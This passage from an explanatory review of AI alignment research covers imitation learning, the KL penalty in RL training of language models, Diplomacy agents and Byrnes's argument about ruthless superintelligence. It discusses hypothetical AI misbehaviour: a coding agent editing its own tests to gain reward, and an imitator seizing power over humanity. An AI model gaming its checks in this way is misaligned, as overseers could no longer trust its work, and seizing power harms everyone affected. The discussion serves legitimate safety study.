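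In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes doubts that process-based training could work for very capable systems. He argues that it would greatly reduce what they can do, and might leave them unable to do anything significant. He says this depends on his own expectations about how such systems will work.

Christiano and his critic also disagreed about whether governments could ban advanced reinforcement learning. Christiano thought a ban would miss other routes to reward hacking, such as planning against a learned model of what people approve of or repeatedly training a system on its own best attempts. He thought regulators would have to monitor every use of AI, whereas a limit on model size would be easier to enforce. The critic replied that very few countries have nuclear weapons and that rich countries already give up economic growth for other aims, such as by restricting immigration.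 Christiano was open to the comparison with nuclear weapons but thought the world would have to do somewhat better than it had with them.

### Whether imitators are safe only because they are weak

One commenter on Cohen and Hutter's paper objected that some people would want to take control of humanity, but nobody has been able to. If so, human history says little about what an imitator would do with much greater power. The commenter agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because they probably won't become that powerful. On this view, imitation is one of countless ways to make AI safe by keeping it weak, and none of them is a sound basis for long-term safety.

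Another commenter replied that most people lose interest in power well before they could threaten everyone. Someone who receives ten million dollars is more likely to invest it than to risk it in pursuit of ten trillion. People also gain power gradually, so a good imitator would avoid gaining it suddenly. The first commenter was unconvinced. They would have been surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take ten trillion dollars without others' consent, assuming they could keep and spend it.

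The objection is stronger against Cohen and Hutter's claim that an imitator wouldn't seize control than against their claim that it wouldn't then accept human extinction. The first commenter was also fairly confident that most people wouldn't want extinction, but stressed that nobody has direct evidence of what they would do with enormous power. An imitator with that much power therefore seems more likely to become a tyrant than to wipe people out, which is much less reassuring than the paper's title suggests.

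### Byrnes's dilemma

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that superintelligence will be ruthless by default, whether or not it comes from language models. If language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, Byrnes expects that they will never go far beyond human knowledge, and that developers will eventually build superintelligence in some other way. He thinks this is the more likely case. To get language models far beyond human knowledge, he argues, someone would have to add the full power of consequentialism, the search for actions that bring about desired results, and this would make them ruthless too.

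He supports this with a thought experiment. Put millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a comparable position invented language, science and industry without outside help. Byrnes argues that language models couldn't do the same by imitation alone:

1. The models have to retain their discoveries. They can't simply keep them as notes, because they struggle with large bodies of interconnected ideas that were absent from their training. A model trained before anyone had invented linear algebra would not master the subject by reading notes on it.
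2. Their parameters therefore have to change as they learn, and something has to select which new ideas to train on.
3. If the models keep whatever seems right to them, some mistakes will get through, later work will build on those mistakes, and the errors will compound.
4. If the selection depends on what actually works, it amounts to an objective. Over the centuries, the effect of that objective will replace nearly everything the models learned from people.

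One reader replied that people do invent new fields, so a system that couldn't would be a bad imitator, which isn't a fault of imitation itself. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying an advanced subject, but he doubts that it can learn the process by which the person came to understand the subject well enough to use it on one nobody has invented.

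Another reader suggested that developers could keep training the system's character as it learned, and that its existing values would also affect what it took from new experiences, as people's values do. This reader thought the result would more likely than not be "nice AIs". Byrnes replied that people who expect continual learning to work out well rarely specify where the training signal will come from.

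Most people pursue goals without being ruthless, which Byrnes attributes to their innate social instincts. He thinks an equivalent for AI probably exists and is trying to find it, but he considers the problem unsolved. He says he would be confused if a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no pretraining, turned out not to be ruthless.

The dilemma is strongest for systems that have to make centuries of progress by themselves. Greenblatt thinks people could do almost everything they want with AI systems that don't use strategies beyond human understanding. In ordinary research, people can also check each new idea before anyone trains a system on it, so human judgement still helps decide which ideas are selected. Checking slows progress, and Byrnes expects that companies won't accept the delay, because the market for systems that can work without people would be enormous.

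### When human-like play wins

Staying close to human behaviour can also make a system perform better. The clearest example is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. All move at once, and they need one another's help to make progress. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they have to recognise offers of cooperation from moves alone.

Self-play without human data is a poor way to train an agent to play with people. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA from scratch to play the board game Diplomacy. It became superhuman at a two-player version, but in the seven-player game its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games.

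Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept the agent's planning close to human play. They first cloned a policy τ from recorded games. When planning a move, the agent assumes that every player wants to maximise

expected score − λ × KL(π ‖ τ),

where π is that player's policy and λ is the weight of the penalty. The agent repeatedly estimates how well each possible move would do against the other players' current policies, then adjusts all the policies. This is the same trade-off as in the KL-penalised training of language models, so each move's final probability is proportional to τ(move) × exp(score / λ).

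The table applies this formula to an invented position in which people rarely play the move with the highest estimated score.

| Move | Human players | Estimated score | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | 50% | 0.20 | 47.5% | 26.6% | under 0.1% |
| Support a neighbour | 49% | 0.30 | 51.4% | 71.0% | 24.8% |
| Unusual attack | 1% | 0.35 | 1.1% | 2.4% | 75.2% |

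With a large λ, the agent plays much as people do, including their weaker moves. With a moderate λ, it favours the better of the common moves. With a small λ, it relies on its own estimate of how good a move is, even if people seldom make that move. That estimate may be wrong, because it depends on how the other players will respond to an unfamiliar move.

Jacob and colleagues found that their agent predicted human moves as accurately as the cloned policy did, and played much better. In chess and Go, keeping the search close to human play made it stronger than imitation and better at predicting people's moves.

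Later in 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues extended the method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They used a range of values for λ instead of one, because some players are more predictable than others. The agent plays with a small λ but allows for opponents who stay closer to ordinary human habits. They also trained it by self-play with the same penalty. They entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than any other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third in a rating of all the players.

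The benefit of staying close to human behaviour depends on having human partners. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player with an optimal strategy can't do worse on average than the game's fair result, however strange the opponent's moves are. Systems such as AlphaZero can therefore ignore human conventions without doing worse. But in Diplomacy, a move meant to request help is useless if nobody recognises it. Seven copies of a self-trained agent could still cooperate well using conventions that no person would understand.

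A coding agent that works alone against a test suite is closer to the AlphaZero case, since a fix can pass whether or not a person would have written it. But colleagues have to review the code and maintain it for years, and the test score doesn't measure how easy that is. A KL penalty may therefore seem only to hurt performance on a benchmark, even when it makes the agent better to work with.

### The KL penalty in reasoning training

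Developers of reasoning models have mostly moved away from imitating human behaviour. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how companies turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning after scaling up pretraining further brought little progress. This produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei writes that imitation is useful until a model can make reasonable attempts of its own. After that, he says, practitioners generally avoid it, because a model has different strengths from people and uses them better when it learns from its own attempts.

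Many published training methods since 2025 have also dropped the KL penalty. They give three main reasons:

- **The model has to change a lot.** Qiying Yu and colleagues, who published the DAPO method in March 2025, argue that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary.
- **The reward is reliable.** Zichen Liu and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), point out that a learned reward model is accurate only near the data it was trained on, which is why RLHF needs a penalty. A program that checks answers doesn't have this weakness.
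- **The penalty uses computing power.** Developers have to keep a copy of the base policy in memory and run it on every response. Mistral gave this reason for its Magistral model in 2025, and *iGRPO* (2026) tested several small penalties before setting the weight to zero to reduce overhead.

Trusting the checking program makes sense when a maths problem has one correct answer, but much less sense when a coding agent can edit its own tests.

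The gain from dropping the penalty is hard to measure. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on a 2024 mathematics competition when trained with DAPO, and 30% with a basic version of the same training. But Yu and colleagues attribute the whole difference to five other changes and report no separate gain from removing the penalty. One of those changes also weakens a different restraint, which stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by 20% in a single update. DAPO raises this limit to 28% so that rare tokens can become common faster. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the best strength for the penalty varies by subject, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

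Other developers keep the penalty. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for research on catalysts, uses one to prevent worse language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs". *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, gives the penalty a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. Nvidia's *ProRL* also has a penalty but periodically replaces the base policy with a recent version of the model being trained. This makes long training runs possible, but the penalty no longer measures how far the model has moved from the original model, let alone from human behaviour.

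Weakening the penalty can also reduce performance. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move through a scene until it reached a particular viewpoint. After supervised fine-tuning, it succeeded 24.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 15.0% with a penalty weight of 0.05 and to 9.4% with a weight of 0.01. The model also got worse at judging when to stop.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a standard training method with and without a penalty that kept the model close to the version of itself that had produced the latest batch of attempts. Without the penalty, the method collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task. These models had learned from scratch, so the penalty stabilised training without keeping them close to human behaviour.

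Whether a recipe includes a KL penalty is therefore a poor guide to its safety. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used a weight of only 0.001. At that weight, a coding agent that always edited the tests would lose about 0.007 in reward for its 6.9 nats of divergence, while earning 0.4 more than an agent that always tried to fix the bug. (The comparison is rough, because these training methods also rescale the reward.) The way developers calculate the penalty matters too. *CatalyticMLLM* averages it over the length of the response, so 6.9 nats in a 1,000-token response would count as only 0.0069 even before the weight was applied. Penalties this weak can help keep training stable, but they would not stop a model from adopting a hack that increases its reward.
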